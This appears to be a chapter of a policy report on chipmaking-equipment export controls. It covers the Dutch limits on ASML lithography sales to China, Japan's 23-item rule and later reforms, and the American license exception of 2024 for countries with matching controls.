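American companies make most kinds of chipmaking tool, but no advanced lithography machines. Those come from ASML, whose only serious competitor is Nikon of Japan, which competes only in DUV machines. The American rules of October 2022 left ASML largely free to sell DUV machines to Chinese factories. BIS normally claims authority over a foreign-made machine bound for China only if American parts and software make up more than a quarter of its value, and ASML's DUV machines were generally below that threshold. To restrict those sales, Washington could either extend the reach of American law or persuade the Dutch government to use Dutch law.

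The United States had persuaded the Dutch once before. It began pressing them over EUV machines in 2018, and Dutch officials then stopped renewing ASML's export licences, according to Caixin Global's *US-led chip talks targeting China closer to deal, ASML says* (2023). ASML has been unable to sell its most advanced machines to China since 2019. EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so the Dutch government could block these sales without a new rule or other members' agreement.

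DUV machines were harder to restrict because the Wassenaar list did not cover the best of them, immersion machines. The Dutch government first had to write a new control. Immersion machines hold a film of water between the lens and the silicon wafer to sharpen the image. They cannot print features as fine as an EUV machine can in one exposure, but a manufacturer can make finer lines by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. SMIC has made chips of the 7-nanometre generation this way.

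### The understanding of January 2023

In a letter to parliament on 1 December 2022, Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch minister for foreign trade, said she could not discuss other governments' positions. The letter is in *Wapenexportbeleid* (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the lower house's file on arms exports. She attached an annex that only members could read, and the house had two closed briefings that month. On 12 December the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported an agreement to limit exports of chip technology to China. When members asked about it, the government referred them to the letter and the second briefing, according to a Tweede Kamer (2022) paper.

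On 27 January 2023 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the United States had secured an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan at talks in Washington. According to DutchNews.nl's *Details of Dutch US chip technology deal sketchy* (2023), the deal would extend some of the October 2022 controls to Dutch and Japanese companies, including ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. The next day, industry sources in China and the United States told Caixin Global that there was a deal. One of them said Dutch officials had not yet briefed local firms on the details.

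In a statement the same day, ASML (2023) said it understood that governments had taken steps towards an agreement on advanced chipmaking technology, "including but not limited to advanced lithography tools". In February the company said the terms "remain confidential for now" (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). At the end of that month the Japanese trade ministry had still announced nothing, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023).

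The three governments have never published a text of their agreement, and there may not be one. It is also unknown whether the Dutch promised only to require licences or also to refuse them to Chinese buyers, and what they got in return. In September 2024 Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt asked whether Washington had promised anything. Reinette Klever, by then the trade minister, answered in *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (Klever, 2024) that she did not comment on talks with foreign partners.

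The controls that followed are the best evidence of what the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed. The Netherlands and Japan both announced controls on chipmaking tools in March 2023. When BIS revised its rule that October, its limits for lithography machines matched the Dutch ones to a hundredth of a nanometre. Officials had probably settled the specifications together, though each government presented its list as its own decision.

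### The letter of March 2023 and Russia's veto

Schreinemacher announced the Dutch controls on 8 March 2023, in a letter that appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She was much more open about Russia's veto than American officials had been in October. She wrote that controls work best when many countries adopt them, so the Netherlands would submit proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement. But she expected that consensus was unlikely, because Russia, a member, could block the proposals. The government would therefore set up a national list in parallel, because it needed to control the technology as soon as possible for security reasons.

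This is good evidence that the veto shaped the Dutch measures, but weaker evidence that it caused them. The government had decided to control the machines before it knew what would happen to its proposals, and it was in a hurry. The Dutch regulation took effect on 1 September 2023, while a proposal made that March could have passed no earlier than the Plenary in late November, after which the European Union would still have had to change its own list. Schreinemacher also wrote that talks with international partners had shown the need for extra controls, though she did not name the United States.

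Russia's veto mattered more for how long the national list would last, since without it the list might have been temporary, kept only until Wassenaar adopted the same entries. Derk Jan Eppink, a member of parliament for the right-wing party JA21, asked how long the restriction would apply, and Schreinemacher (2023), in *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)*, replied that the government had set no end date. The Dutch submissions to Wassenaar and Russia's responses remain confidential.

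### What the regulation of September 2023 caught

The regulation forbids anyone to export the listed equipment, software or technology from the Netherlands without the minister's licence. Its annex, in Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the text in the official gazette, sets two tests for DUV machines. The first concerns the smallest feature that a machine can print, which the annex calculates as

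0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture of the lens.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. ASML's immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a minimum feature size of 36 nanometres. A good dry DUV machine, which uses no water, has an aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometres. The limit is 45 nanometres, so the test covers immersion machines but not dry ones.

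The Wassenaar list already had an entry with the same formula and the same limit of 45 nanometres, but it used a factor of 0.35 where the Dutch used 0.25. With 0.35, the result for an immersion machine is 50 nanometres, so the machine is not controlled. The lower factor is the physical limit for a single exposure, so it better reflects what the best factories can achieve with a machine. AI chips needed a new kind of entry, but for lithography, changing this one number would have achieved much of what the Dutch control did, although Russia could still have blocked the change.

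The second test is overlay, or how accurately a machine places a new pattern on one it has already printed. Manufacturers that expose a layer several times depend on this accuracy because alignment errors distort the finished lines. The 2023 regulation covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. Two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, remained free of Dutch control.

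The annex also listed some deposition tools, including machines that add metal one atomic layer at a time to set the voltage at which a transistor switches. Another Dutch company, ASM International, is a leading maker of these machines. Two other entries covered pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off EUV masks, and the equipment for making them.

The government expected 24 licence applications at first and then 20 a year. That is few for a rule that applies to every destination outside the European Union, including Taiwan and South Korea, but one licence can cover many machines.

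### A national list under European law

EU countries license exports under the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which sets out a common control list in Annex I. Article 9 allows a member state to require licences for other items on grounds of public security or human rights. The Netherlands had already given its trade minister this power in a decree on strategic goods, so Schreinemacher could create the Dutch list by ministerial order, without a vote in parliament.

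The member state must then notify the European Commission and the other member states, and the Commission publishes the list. The Netherlands, Spain and Finland contributed to the July 2026 compilation of these lists (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). Under Article 10, other member states can use a published list without adopting it. For example, if German officials learn that a German company is about to export something on the Dutch list, and they suspect a use that threatens public security or human rights, they can tell the company it needs a German licence.

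Schreinemacher did not expect much from Article 10 when she wrote to parliament. It was new, no government had yet invoked it, and few member states had companies that made such equipment. But the weak take-up may leave a gap, because the Dutch regulation does not apply to deliveries inside the European Union. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* quotes Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the Commission, warning that goods controlled in one member state can move freely to another and leave the Union from there.

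For lithography machines, which are much harder to move than software, the gap is probably small. When Eppink asked about resale through third countries, Schreinemacher answered that a buyer cannot simply install such a large and complex system somewhere else. She added that staff from the Netherlands also have to help set it up, and that this work needs its own export licences.

### Withdrawn licences, older machines and later additions

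ASML continued to sell controlled machines to China after the new requirement took effect, under a Dutch licence to ship two of the models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, during 2023. On 1 January 2024 the company announced that the government had recently revoked part of the licence. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), this affected a small number of customers in China. The regulation lets the minister withdraw a licence if the application was inaccurate, if the exporter broke the conditions, or for reasons of foreign and security policy. ASML reported no breach, so policy is the most likely ground.

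By then the United States had put its own controls on the older immersion machines. In its rule of October 2023, BIS dropped the usual test of American content for machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. Any American part brought such a machine under American law if it was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. ASML confirmed that the rule restricted some of its immersion machines at a limited number of factories. ASML could therefore need permission from Washington, but not from The Hague, to ship a Dutch machine out of the Netherlands.

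BIS had exempted machines that the exporting country put on its own control list. On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government published an extension of its list to exactly this overlay range, 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres, which took effect the next day. ASML now had to apply to the Dutch government for licences to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) justifies the extension on the grounds that these machines, too, could help to make chips for advanced military uses, and does not mention the American rule.

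With the extension, the Dutch government regained the decision over exports of a Dutch product, and the United States got a licence requirement that applied to every buyer outside the European Union, not only to certain Chinese factories. The Dutch also adopted technical limits that BIS had published eleven months earlier. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), Klever said she had acted "for reasons of security". That may well be true, but security alone does not explain why the government chose those limits at that moment.

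The Netherlands expanded its controls again in January 2025, six weeks after BIS had tightened its own on chipmaking tools. From 1 April exporters needed a Dutch licence for additional deposition and cleaning equipment and for machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) also lists software that corrects the patterns on DUV masks. Another entry covers equipment that raises the output of a controlled lithography machine by at least 1 per cent, which a factory unable to buy another machine might otherwise have used to upgrade the ones it had.

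In November 2025 the newest immersion machines moved from the Dutch list to the European Union's common list. The older machines and most of the 2025 additions remained on the Dutch list, according to Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025). The same order abolished a second national list, which Klever had introduced in October 2024 for other sensitive technologies, because the common list now contained everything on it. The Dutch list of chipmaking equipment was still in force in July 2026, when the Commission republished it.

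### Country-neutral controls and their critics

Dutch ministers have consistently described these measures as country-neutral, and the regulation does not name China. When Eppink asked why, Schreinemacher replied that officials judge each application separately, considering the product, its capabilities, the end user and the country of destination. The licence requirement therefore applies regardless of destination, but officials can still refuse exports to Chinese buyers more often than to others. The only customers ASML mentioned when it lost part of its licence were in China. Despite the neutral wording, China's Commerce Ministry criticised the 2024 extension, Mobile World Live reported.

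Dutch policy still differs from American policy because Dutch officials do not start with a presumption of denial. Eppink worried that this would create grey areas that could let Dutch technology end up in the wrong hands. Schreinemacher answered that the risk varies between sales to the same country.

The government assesses applications with three aims in mind. It wants to prevent unwanted uses of Dutch goods, such as in weapons, avoid strategic dependence on others, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The cabinet adopted these aims on 18 December 2020, almost two years before the American chip rules, which supports its claim to an independent policy, although American pressure over EUV machines began even earlier. The second and third aims fit poorly with Article 9, which allows national lists only for public security or human rights. In the explanation of the 2023 regulation,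 ministry lawyers relied mainly on military uses and added a vague reference to other long-term security interests of the Netherlands and its allies.

Dassen asked Klever more searching questions in September 2024. He argued that Chinese companies could make advanced chips only by combining older ASML machines with advanced American etching tools. The United States had pressed the Dutch to stop EUV sales, he said, while letting its own companies keep selling those tools until October 2022. He did not mention the restrictions that BIS put on SMIC in December 2020, but they were strictest for items needed only at the 10-nanometre generation and below, and many etching tools have wider uses. Klever did not dispute the history. She replied that the government shared its partners' concerns and wanted a level playing field, and that each country makes its own assessment.

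Dassen also suggested that the controls would push China to develop its own lithography, and that Europe would then lose one of its few sources of leverage. Klever took note of this view without answering it, and added that an export control is not an export ban. Asked about the cost, she said it was up to ASML to explain the effect on its business. She had not studied the precise consequences of granting or refusing individual licences, and they played no part in licensing decisions.

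ASML's public objections have been mild. Just before the January 2023 deal it urged governments to be "careful", according to The Sun's *Tech company ASML urges caution amid US-China feud*. It also repeatedly told investors that it expected no material effect on its 2023 results. Much of its business in China was with factories making older kinds of chip, and the first Dutch controls did not restrict those sales.

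### Servicing machines already in China

A lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment for as long as a factory uses it. Ending this servicing can therefore reduce a Chinese manufacturer's existing output, whereas a ban on new sales limits how far it can expand. The Netherlands and the United States disagree about ending servicing, which is a much more drastic step.

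Dutch law has covered part of this work since 2023, because the regulation applies to specially designed parts, software and technology as well as to whole machines. The 2024 extension added the same supplies for the older immersion machines. Bloomberg had reported in August 2024 that the government planned not to renew some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China. When Dassen asked whether this was true, Klever neither confirmed nor denied it, and said only that requiring a licence did not mean refusing one.

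In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed to go further with the MATCH Act, which would press allies to align their controls with American ones. The current trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that companies might need a licence to maintain advanced equipment at certain factories, even equipment they had delivered years before, and that officials would start from a presumption of denial (Sjoerdsma 2026). If allies did not adopt such controls, the United States could impose them on exports from those countries.

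Sjoerdsma objected to this on principle, because each country is responsible for its own laws and Dutch policy is to judge every application on its merits. He also warned that such broad measures could cut Dutch chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position. A member asked whether ASML might face claims for breach of contract if it had to abandon customers. Sjoerdsma did not address that directly in his June answers, but referred to replies he had given in May.

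A ban on servicing could also weaken enforcement. Schreinemacher had described the involvement of Dutch staff as one of the safeguards against diversion, since the machines are hard to move and restart without them. If ASML's engineers stopped visiting Chinese factories, the company and the Dutch government would know less about where the machines were and what they were making. Supporters of a ban can reply that this knowledge is of little use if the factories keep making advanced chips.

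Trust between the two governments was already strained. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied it, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The following month Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Dutch authorities saw no reason for enforcement action at that point (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026). He agreed with his questioner that unproven allegations or foreign pressure must not steer Dutch controls.

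The Dutch have kept cooperating with Washington while opposing a US bill to curb ASML's sales to China. In June, while trade minister Sjoerdsma was in Washington lobbying against the bill, he signed a declaration joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all if the bill became law (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

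## Japan: 23 categories of chipmaking equipment and a wider reform

For a Chinese factory that cannot get an immersion lithography machine from ASML, the only other supplier is Nikon of Japan. Japanese firms matter more at other steps of chipmaking. Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research in deposition and etching, and it makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film for EUV lithography and develop the film after exposure. Tech Wire Asia's *Japan joins the US by restricting chipmaking gear exports to China* mentions Screen Holdings as a supplier of wafer-cleaning tools and Lasertec as a supplier of EUV mask-testing equipment.

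The American and Dutch controls would have been weaker without Japan, because a Chinese manufacturer that lost access to an American etching machine could often have ordered a Japanese one. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* argues that the United States acting alone could reshape China's chip industry in the short term, but that the policy might have backfired disastrously later if Japanese and Dutch companies had filled the gaps. Japan joined the January 2023 understanding with the United States and the Netherlands, and published a draft rule two months later.

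### The rule of July 2023

On 31 March 2023 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) proposed adding 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to Japan's control list. On 23 May it issued the final rule, which took effect on 23 July. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 already let METI add items by ministerial ordinance, so it needed no new law.

CISTEC, a Japanese association that advises exporters on these controls, described all 23 categories in its summary of the draft, *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023). Eleven are for deposition, four for lithography, three for cleaning, three for etching, one for annealing (heating a film to remove tiny gaps) and one for inspecting EUV masks. Many entries describe a process, such as growing tungsten only on chosen parts of a wafer, or filling narrow trenches with insulator without leaving holes. The lithography group covers immersion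 machines, coating and developing machines for EUV, pellicles that protect EUV masks, and equipment for making those pellicles. METI also controlled the technology needed to design or manufacture the listed machines.

Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the trade minister, said the rule was meant to keep high-performance chips out of military use. He described it as a supplement to the Wassenaar Arrangement that also took account of other countries' latest controls. He said Japan would work with its allies to add the same items to the Wassenaar list, but would not wait for that to happen. Schreinemacher had announced the same plan for the Dutch controls three weeks earlier and had spoken more openly about Russia.

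Chinese buyers had almost four months between the announcement and the start date. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data cited in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor* (2025). Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. CSIS calls this a massive stockpiling effort, which is plausible, but the total includes machines for older kinds of chip, so it does not measure how much of the newly listed equipment China bought before the start date.

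### Two licensing procedures

Like the Dutch regulation, the Japanese rule names no country, and exporters need a licence for every destination. For 42 favoured destinations, a company with good internal controls can get a general bulk licence and ship repeatedly without applying each time. Nishimura said that exports to about 160 other countries, including China, would require individual licences.

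According to CISTEC, the favoured destinations are the participating states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, minus Russia and Japan itself, plus two chipmaking economies, Taiwan and Singapore. METI in effect based its list of trusted buyers on the forum's membership. The list happens to have 42 destinations, the same as the number of Wassenaar members, and this has caused confusion. *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, wrongly describes all 42 as members.

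Hogan Lovells also writes that exports to China come under a "specific" bulk licence, which covers repeated sales to one established customer. Nishimura's statement is better evidence, and Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) likewise reported that sales to China would need individual permission. The second half of that headline means "with exports to China in mind".

Few of the 160 countries have factories that could use such machines, though Israel, where Intel makes advanced processors, is one. The requirement therefore falls mainly on China. It is still milder than the American rule of 2022. Nishimura said that METI could approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use, and CSIS cites a Reuters report of July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial.

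### The Japanese list beside the American and Dutch ones

In October 2022 BIS had added only deposition machines to its list of chipmaking tools. CISTEC calculated that one Japanese entry, on plating cobalt and related processes, covered about 95 per cent or more of the American addition. The other ten Japanese deposition entries went beyond what BIS had added. The American controls were still stricter overall, because BIS separately restricted supplies to advanced Chinese factories.

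A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expanded its list in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The new American entries appear to include counterparts to nearly all 23 Japanese items, but CISTEC's descriptions are too short to show whether the technical limits match. The table leaves out older entries that all three countries had taken from Wassenaar.

| Process | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 | United States, October 2023 |
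|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Metal layers, chiefly cobalt and tungsten | 11 entries for metals, insulators, silicon and EUV masks | A few entries, including one for metals that set a transistor's switching voltage | Similar range to Japan's |
| Lithography | None | Immersion machines, EUV coating and developing machines, pellicles, pellicle-making equipment | Immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, pellicles, pellicle-making equipment | Same kinds as Japan |
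| Etching | None | Three entries, one for etching with liquid chemicals | None | Dry and wet etching |
| Cleaning | None | Three entries | None | Three entries |
| Annealing | None | One entry | None | One entry |
| Inspection | None | EUV masks | None | EUV masks |

The Dutch list was much shorter, mostly because Dutch companies make fewer kinds of tool. The difference in lithography mattered more in practice. In October 2023, BIS extended its authority over older immersion machines but exempted those that the exporting country already controlled. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) names Japan as the only country that qualified at the time, so Japan's list must have covered these machines. Until the Netherlands also controlled them in September 2024, Nikon needed a Japanese licence to export this kind of machine, while ASML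 could export it without a Dutch licence.

The three governments may have worked from a common technical draft. BIS wrote that its tool controls would apply "pending adoption through the Wassenaar Arrangement", and it moved them into existing entries on the American list because it expected the forum to adopt them. It also answered an objection that Wassenaar's experts would probably have raised. BIS had dropped an earlier control on etching machines in 2015 because countries outside the forum could supply them, but it said that only participating states supplied the more precise machines in the new entry. That argument would suit a proposal to Wassenaar, though any such proposal remains confidential.

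### What Japanese law does not cover

Once a listed machine has left Japan under a METI licence, Japanese law does not require another licence if the buyer sends it on to a third country. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* explains that METI can ask an exporter to promise to report such a resale, but cannot punish an exporter that breaks the promise. Unlike the United States, Japan does not stop its citizens who live abroad from working for advanced Chinese chipmakers, and parliament would have to amend the Act before Japan could do so.

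Kevin Wolf told the US Senate in February 2023 that the deal with the Netherlands and Japan would also leave out components for China's own toolmakers and any equivalent of the American Entity List. Japan keeps a list of foreign organisations that exporters should treat with caution, but CSIS found that it covered only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Global Trade Alert records that Japan added 42 organisations from China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere in January 2025. According to CSIS's survey that March, they did not include Chinese AI or chip companies listed for the broader reasons Washington gives.

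Japan had already learned that companies can legally avoid an export control by moving production abroad. In July 2019 it began to require individual licences for sales to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese firms then moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. Production of a complex machine would be harder to relocate, and since 2023 companies have needed a licence to send the relevant technology abroad, though a bulk licence might be enough for South Korea.

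### The "turning point" report of April 2024

An advisory subcommittee of METI reviewed the whole system over the winter of 2023–24. Its main finding, according to METI's English announcement, *Interim Report of the Subcommittee on Security Export Control Policy* (2024), was that the traditional framework of non-proliferation controls "has reached a turning point".

The full Japanese text, METI's *中間報告* (2024), describes many problems with the Wassenaar Arrangement besides Russia's veto. When the Arrangement began, its members were worried about countries without advanced industry and about terrorists who bought finished weapons. A state with a strong industrial base poses a different problem because it can buy civilian or second-rate technology and develop it for military use. The subcommittee also pointed to China and Israel, which have become suppliers of sensitive technology outside the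 forum, and to drones built with electronic parts that anyone can buy. The Arrangement would have had trouble with these problems even if Russia had not been a member.

Many of its proposals concerned catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted goods that might end up in weapons. For conventional weapons and most destinations, Japan's catch-all control applied only after METI had told the exporter to seek a licence. This penalised careful companies, because a firm that asked METI about a doubtful customer might be told to seek a licence, while a competitor that did not ask could go ahead with the sale. The subcommittee wanted exporters of a defined range of goods to apply on their own initiative when they found a serious risk. METI would publish warning signs and supply information about suspicious buyers. The subcommittee also wanted METI to be able to intervene, as a last resort,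 in sales routed through trusted countries. The revised catch-all control took effect in October 2025.

Japan was also concerned about technology transfers, because a government cannot take back knowledge once it has been shared. Mondaq's *Introduction of a Prior Notification System for Overseas Technology Transfers* explains that since December 2024, companies have had to report certain transfers to METI before signing the contract. METI's initial plan covered ten fields, including photoresist (the light-sensitive film used in lithography), carbon fibre and electron microscopes.

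For cooperation abroad, the subcommittee recommended four things:

- If experts in a regime have largely settled a proposal but consensus fails for political or other reasons, Japan should adopt the control together with its allies, at about the same time.
- If the danger is urgent and most members are not yet persuaded, the countries that possess the technology should act first.
- Japan and its allies should share information about refused sales and coordinate their licensing. The other three regimes make a member consult before it approves a sale that another has refused, but Wassenaar does not.
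- Japan should work more closely with countries outside the regimes, particularly Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, where it has long helped officials to build export control systems.

The 2023 rule resembles the second approach, since three equipment-making countries acted within months of each other. The first approach would make more use of the Wassenaar experts' work. All four approaches were meant to supplement the regimes, and the subcommittee wanted Japan to keep proposing items there. Japan also continued to enact the regimes' agreements. METI's *国際輸出管理レジーム会合の合意事項等に係る省令改正等の概要について* (2023) describes one such update, which was based on the 2022 agreements and took effect in February 2024.

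### Additions in 2024 and 2025

On 26 April 2024, two days after the report appeared, METI proposed more controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. It published the final ordinance on 8 July, and from 8 September exporters needed licences for additional chip technology, quantum computers and scanning electron microscopes, which manufacturers can use to examine a chip's structure. France, Britain and Canada had listed quantum and semiconductor items earlier that year, according to CSIS. This looks like the subcommittee's first approach in practice. In March 2026, Global Trade Alert still listed the Japanese requirement as in force.

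METI consulted on another round of controls in January 2025, weeks after BIS had tightened the American rules. The Netherlands announced its own expansion the same month. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* translates parts of the Japanese draft, which covered testing and measuring equipment, chip design software, materials and some chips. The government adopted a revision on 28 March, and it took effect on 28 May. METI's official explanation, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), refers to international coordination and says that some of the technical changes followed agreements at Wassenaar and similar bodies. Japan therefore combined agreed and unagreed controls in a single revision.

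### Washington's request and Tokyo's own policy

China's Commerce Ministry never accepted that these controls were neutral. In May 2023 it said the 23-item rule would seriously damage companies in both countries and disrupt the global chip industry, according to Chinascope, a digest of Chinese media. In April 2024 it warned that the new proposal would harm the stability of supply chains and bilateral trade, according to Caixin's *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Disrupt Global Supply Chain, Ministry Says* (2024). The ministry was right about who would bear the burden, but that does not show that METI would refuse ordinary civilian sales.

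When a reporter asked Nishimura whether the rule was aimed at China, he replied that Japan was not matching or following the American measures of October 2022 but had decided for itself what was necessary. This is hard to accept in full, because Washington had asked Japan to take similar steps and had reached an understanding with it before METI published a draft. Nishimura also said that METI had considered other countries' controls.

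Japan had its own policy to build on. METI's *Interim Report (Overview)* (2019) records that a METI subcommittee debated the control of critical technology in 2019. In June 2021, more than a year before the American chip rule, the subcommittee concluded that the export control regimes alone were too slow. It recommended that Japan lead the search for a more flexible framework and avoid purely national measures as far as possible. METI later presented the 2023 rule as a result of that advice. But the advice concerned how to cooperate, and it does not explain why Japan listed these machines in the spring of 2023, which American pressure explains much better.

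Japan's own priorities are easier to see in how it used the controls. It kept the power to decide on each sale, declined to copy the American restrictions on people and companies, and justified its list by the risk of military use, without adopting Sullivan's aim of the largest possible technological lead. The 2024 report also endorsed the spirit of a promise that an earlier trade minister, Hiroshi Kajiyama, made to Japanese companies in November 2020. He said they should not cut back their business further than export controls required, and that METI would take the lead in dealing with any unfair demands to break up their supply chains.

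## The September 2024 licence exception for countries with matching controls

Japan's controls on quantum computers and scanning electron microscopes took effect on 8 September 2024. Spain, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy and Australia had already put similar items on their national lists, and more countries followed in the autumn. The United States adopted its own version on 6 September, with a new kind of exemption that let American exporters send the items without a licence to any country that BIS judged to control them in the same way.

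### The national lists of 2023 and 2024

Spain was first, with a list that took effect on 7 June 2023, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2024). CSIS dates the list to 1 August 2024, perhaps confusing it with the decree that contains it, which dates from 1 August 2014. The French government issued an order on 2 February 2024 that applied from 1 March. Hogan Lovells' *France announces new export controls on semi-conductors and quantum equipment and technology* traces the order to Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which the Dutch had used the year before. Britain legislated in March, Italy's list followed on 1 July and Canada's on 20 July, and the Australian Minister for Defence's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2024* (2024) took effect on 1 September. Norway introduced its controls in October.

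None of these governments was carrying out a decision of the Wassenaar Plenary, as Hogan Lovells' *New export controls* notes for Britain. The Export Control Joint Unit, the British licensing office, wrote in *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) that Britain and "a number of like-minded countries" had committed to the new entries.

The wording suggests that these countries worked from a common draft. One entry covers control chips for quantum computers. Many quantum processors work only within a fraction of a degree of absolute zero, where ordinary chips fail, so engineers keep the control chips at a distance and connect them by cables. The number of cables limits the computer's size, and chips that work inside the refrigerator would ease that limit. The French order in the Journal officiel (2024), the UK government's regulations (2024) and the American rule, BIS's *Commerce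 Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), all set the temperature threshold at 4.5 kelvin (−268.65 °C). All three also exclude chips that fall under the same older entry.

The French entry is numbered 3A901.a.15. The corresponding entry for integrated circuits on the EU's common list, 3A001.a, then ended at a.14, so the drafters had probably written the text for the next free place. Canada's entry for quantum computers starts at 34 qubits, the basic units of such a machine, according to WorldECR (2024). The American entry starts at the same number, which the two governments are unlikely to have chosen independently.

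The draft most likely came from Wassenaar's experts. Bromley and Maletta identify three fields in which controls moved from discussion at Wassenaar to national lists, and the American rule covers all three. BIS wrote that "the relevant multilateral regime" had not yet adopted the controls, and it mentioned "the proposal" without saying whose it was. According to CSIS, the VDMA, a German association of machine builders, called on Wassenaar members to enact the proposals they had discussed even if Russia vetoed them.

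Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Takes New Approach for Export Controls on Quantum Computing* describes Russia's membership as the obstacle that BIS had found a way around, although BIS did not blame Russia in the rule. The history of gate-all-around transistors supports this reading. Russia accepted a control on the design software in December 2021, but by 2024 governments were putting the manufacturing know-how on national lists instead. The obvious change between those dates is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although others may have opposed a control on the manufacturing know-how. The veto probably explains these controls better than it explains the American chip rules of October 2022.

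Some countries also listed AI processors. The British list includes graphics processors and other accelerators, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Expands Export Controls to Semiconductor and Other Emerging Technologies*. A Finnish decree published by Edilex (2024) covers processors with a total performance of 6,000 or more. If Finland calculates this figure as BIS does, its limit covers Nvidia's H200 but not the A100. These entries suggest that a draft on processors was circulating by March 2024, five months after BIS promised to submit its chip controls to Wassenaar. BIS left AI chips out of its September rule because it already had its own limits for them, and the new exemption does not apply to them.

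### What the American rule did

BIS added 18 entries to its list and revised nine. Several new entries cover quantum computers and what researchers need to build them, including refrigerators, amplifiers, test equipment and purified silicon and germanium. Others cover 3D printers for metal parts, coatings that protect ceramic parts in jet engines, and the know-how for manufacturing gate-all-around transistors. BIS also listed EUV masks, along with electron microscopes and software that a competitor could use to recover a chip's design from pictures of it.

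The quantum entry uses two measures: the number of qubits that a user can connect and fully control, and how often a basic two-qubit operation goes wrong. BIS argued that neither is enough by itself, because a small machine with very accurate qubits may be easier to scale up than a large, error-prone one, but a large machine can tolerate more errors by using spare qubits to correct them. The error limit therefore loosens as the number of qubits rises, and levels off at one error in a hundred operations for machines with about 2,000 qubits.

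BIS numbered the new entries within the 900 to 979 range, which it set aside for plurilateral controls. It promised to seek multilateral adoption, as it had for its AI chip entries, but this time it cited section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act. The three-year review, which did not apply under the 2022 chip rule, should therefore apply to the new items.

An exporter needs a licence to send these items to any country. This includes Canada, Britain and Australia, which BIS normally exempts from controls of this type, as Mayer Brown's *BIS Adopts Additional Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* (2024) notes. BIS also withdrew most of its usual exemptions for the items, leaving a few narrow ones such as for replacement parts. It decides applications according to the destination:

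- For most Wassenaar members, though not Russia, it presumes approval.
- For China, Russia and other countries that are under a US arms embargo or that it restricts for national security reasons, it presumes denial.
- For everywhere else, including Taiwan, it decides case by case, considering whether the item could add to the military potential of a country in the second group or destabilise the region.

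License Exception IEC ("Implemented Export Controls") removes the licence requirement one item and one country at a time. BIS compares a government's controls on an item with its own. If the technical limits substantially match, it adds the country to that item's row in a table on its website. Exporters can then ship the item there without applying for a licence, and Miller & Chevalier found that they need no special certificate and file no special reports. The exception also covers resale from one eligible country to another.

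A country qualifies based on what it controls, and the rule sets no condition on how it decides licence applications. It could qualify and still let its own companies sell to Chinese buyers whom BIS would refuse. It could not allow such sales of American goods, because those stay under American law after they leave the United States.

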